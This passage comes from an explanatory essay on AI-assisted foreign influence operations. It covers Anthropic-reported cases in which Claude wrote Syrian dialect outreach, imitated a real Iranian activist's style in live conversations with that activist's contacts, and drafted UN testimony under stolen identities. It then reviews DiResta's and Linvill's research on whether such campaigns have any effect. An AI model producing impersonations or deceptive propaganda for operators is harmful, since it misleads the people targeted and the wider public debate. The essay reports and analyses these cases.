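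Other evidence makes the account plausible. Almheiri and colleagues reported no particular trouble with the Syrian dialogues that GPT-5 drafted for their idiom test. The user had also collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, which provided many local concerns and expressions that general training could not match.

Anthropic called the outreach credible, but a Syrian might have noticed things that the company's investigators did not. Claude also served as the expert who checked the dialect, and Burkert and colleagues' grammar test suggests that a model may well approve its own mistakes. The recruiter was also an easier role to play than Julie. A stranger who offers money for information does not have to sound like someone from the same village, and a person who wants the money has a reason to overlook an odd phrase.

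Anthropic linked the exiled Iranians' operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group with its own television and radio stations. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate the activist's style in live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts suspected nothing. The operators were native speakers, but they wanted an LLM because they had to sound like a particular person whom people already trusted.

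Stealing an identity also gave the group years of posts and relationships, which Julie's new account lacked. Claude supplied the style, but the group relied on trust the activist had already built.

The MEK still used a slogan that any politically aware Iranian could recognise as its own. Protesters in 2022 chanted "Woman, Life, Freedom", but much of the operation's material replaced "Life" with "Resistance". The early Instagram posts avoided naming the MEK, yet the operation kept the slogan. Better Persian would not have fixed this, since the MEK presumably wanted its own slogan. The Chinese operators whose cartoons could show Trump but not Xi Jinping worked under a similar constraint.

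The Emirati operation borrowed identities more formally. Its operator copied a Swiss organisation's identity for a front group, took the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, and wrote complete speeches for two named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony as delivered in a live session in one part of its report, but says in its account of the case that it could not confirm any of the testimony reached its audience. If the two speakers appeared, delegates would have had little reason to examine the prose, because real witnesses were reading it.

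### Renée DiResta on production and persuasion

Renée DiResta, who used to analyse influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, begins the essay *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) with the Claude cases. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but sees the open question as whether they influence public opinion.

Even before LLMs, producing propaganda did not guarantee an effect. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" and recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 705,864 tweets these networks had posted, 592,333 (84 per cent) received no likes.

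In 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Those 200 may have belonged to the same network as Data Center Bandwagon, which OpenAI reported. Darren Linvill, who reconstructed some of the activity, found that it had essentially no audience. The 2026 operators could produce far better English than those of 2022, but this does not seem to have brought them more readers. DiResta attributes the failure to mediocre content posted in bulk in the hope that something would catch on. A good model would probably not help operators who work this way.

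DiResta also worries about exaggeration. Some politicians inflated the 200 accounts to 200,000 and claimed the accounts were manufacturing opposition to data centres, which many Americans sincerely oppose. An operation that persuades nobody can still give people an excuse to dismiss their opponents as foreign puppets.

Linvill and Patrick Warren think persuasion may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed them about their new study of 11 false stories about Zelensky's supposed extravagance, including the Cartier story, which a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread over about a year and a half. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could estimate the story's share of the discussion by dividing the number of X posts containing both words by the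 number of all posts about Zelensky. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8 per cent of posts about him.

Linvill argues that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. The yacht rumour reached American senators. But the 8 per cent would include posts that mocked or debunked a story, and the researchers chose stories that were already well documented, which tend to be the ones that spread.

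The study therefore does not answer DiResta's question about public opinion. It measured the stories' share of the discussion about Zelensky, and a person who posts about a Cartier receipt may have disliked him already.
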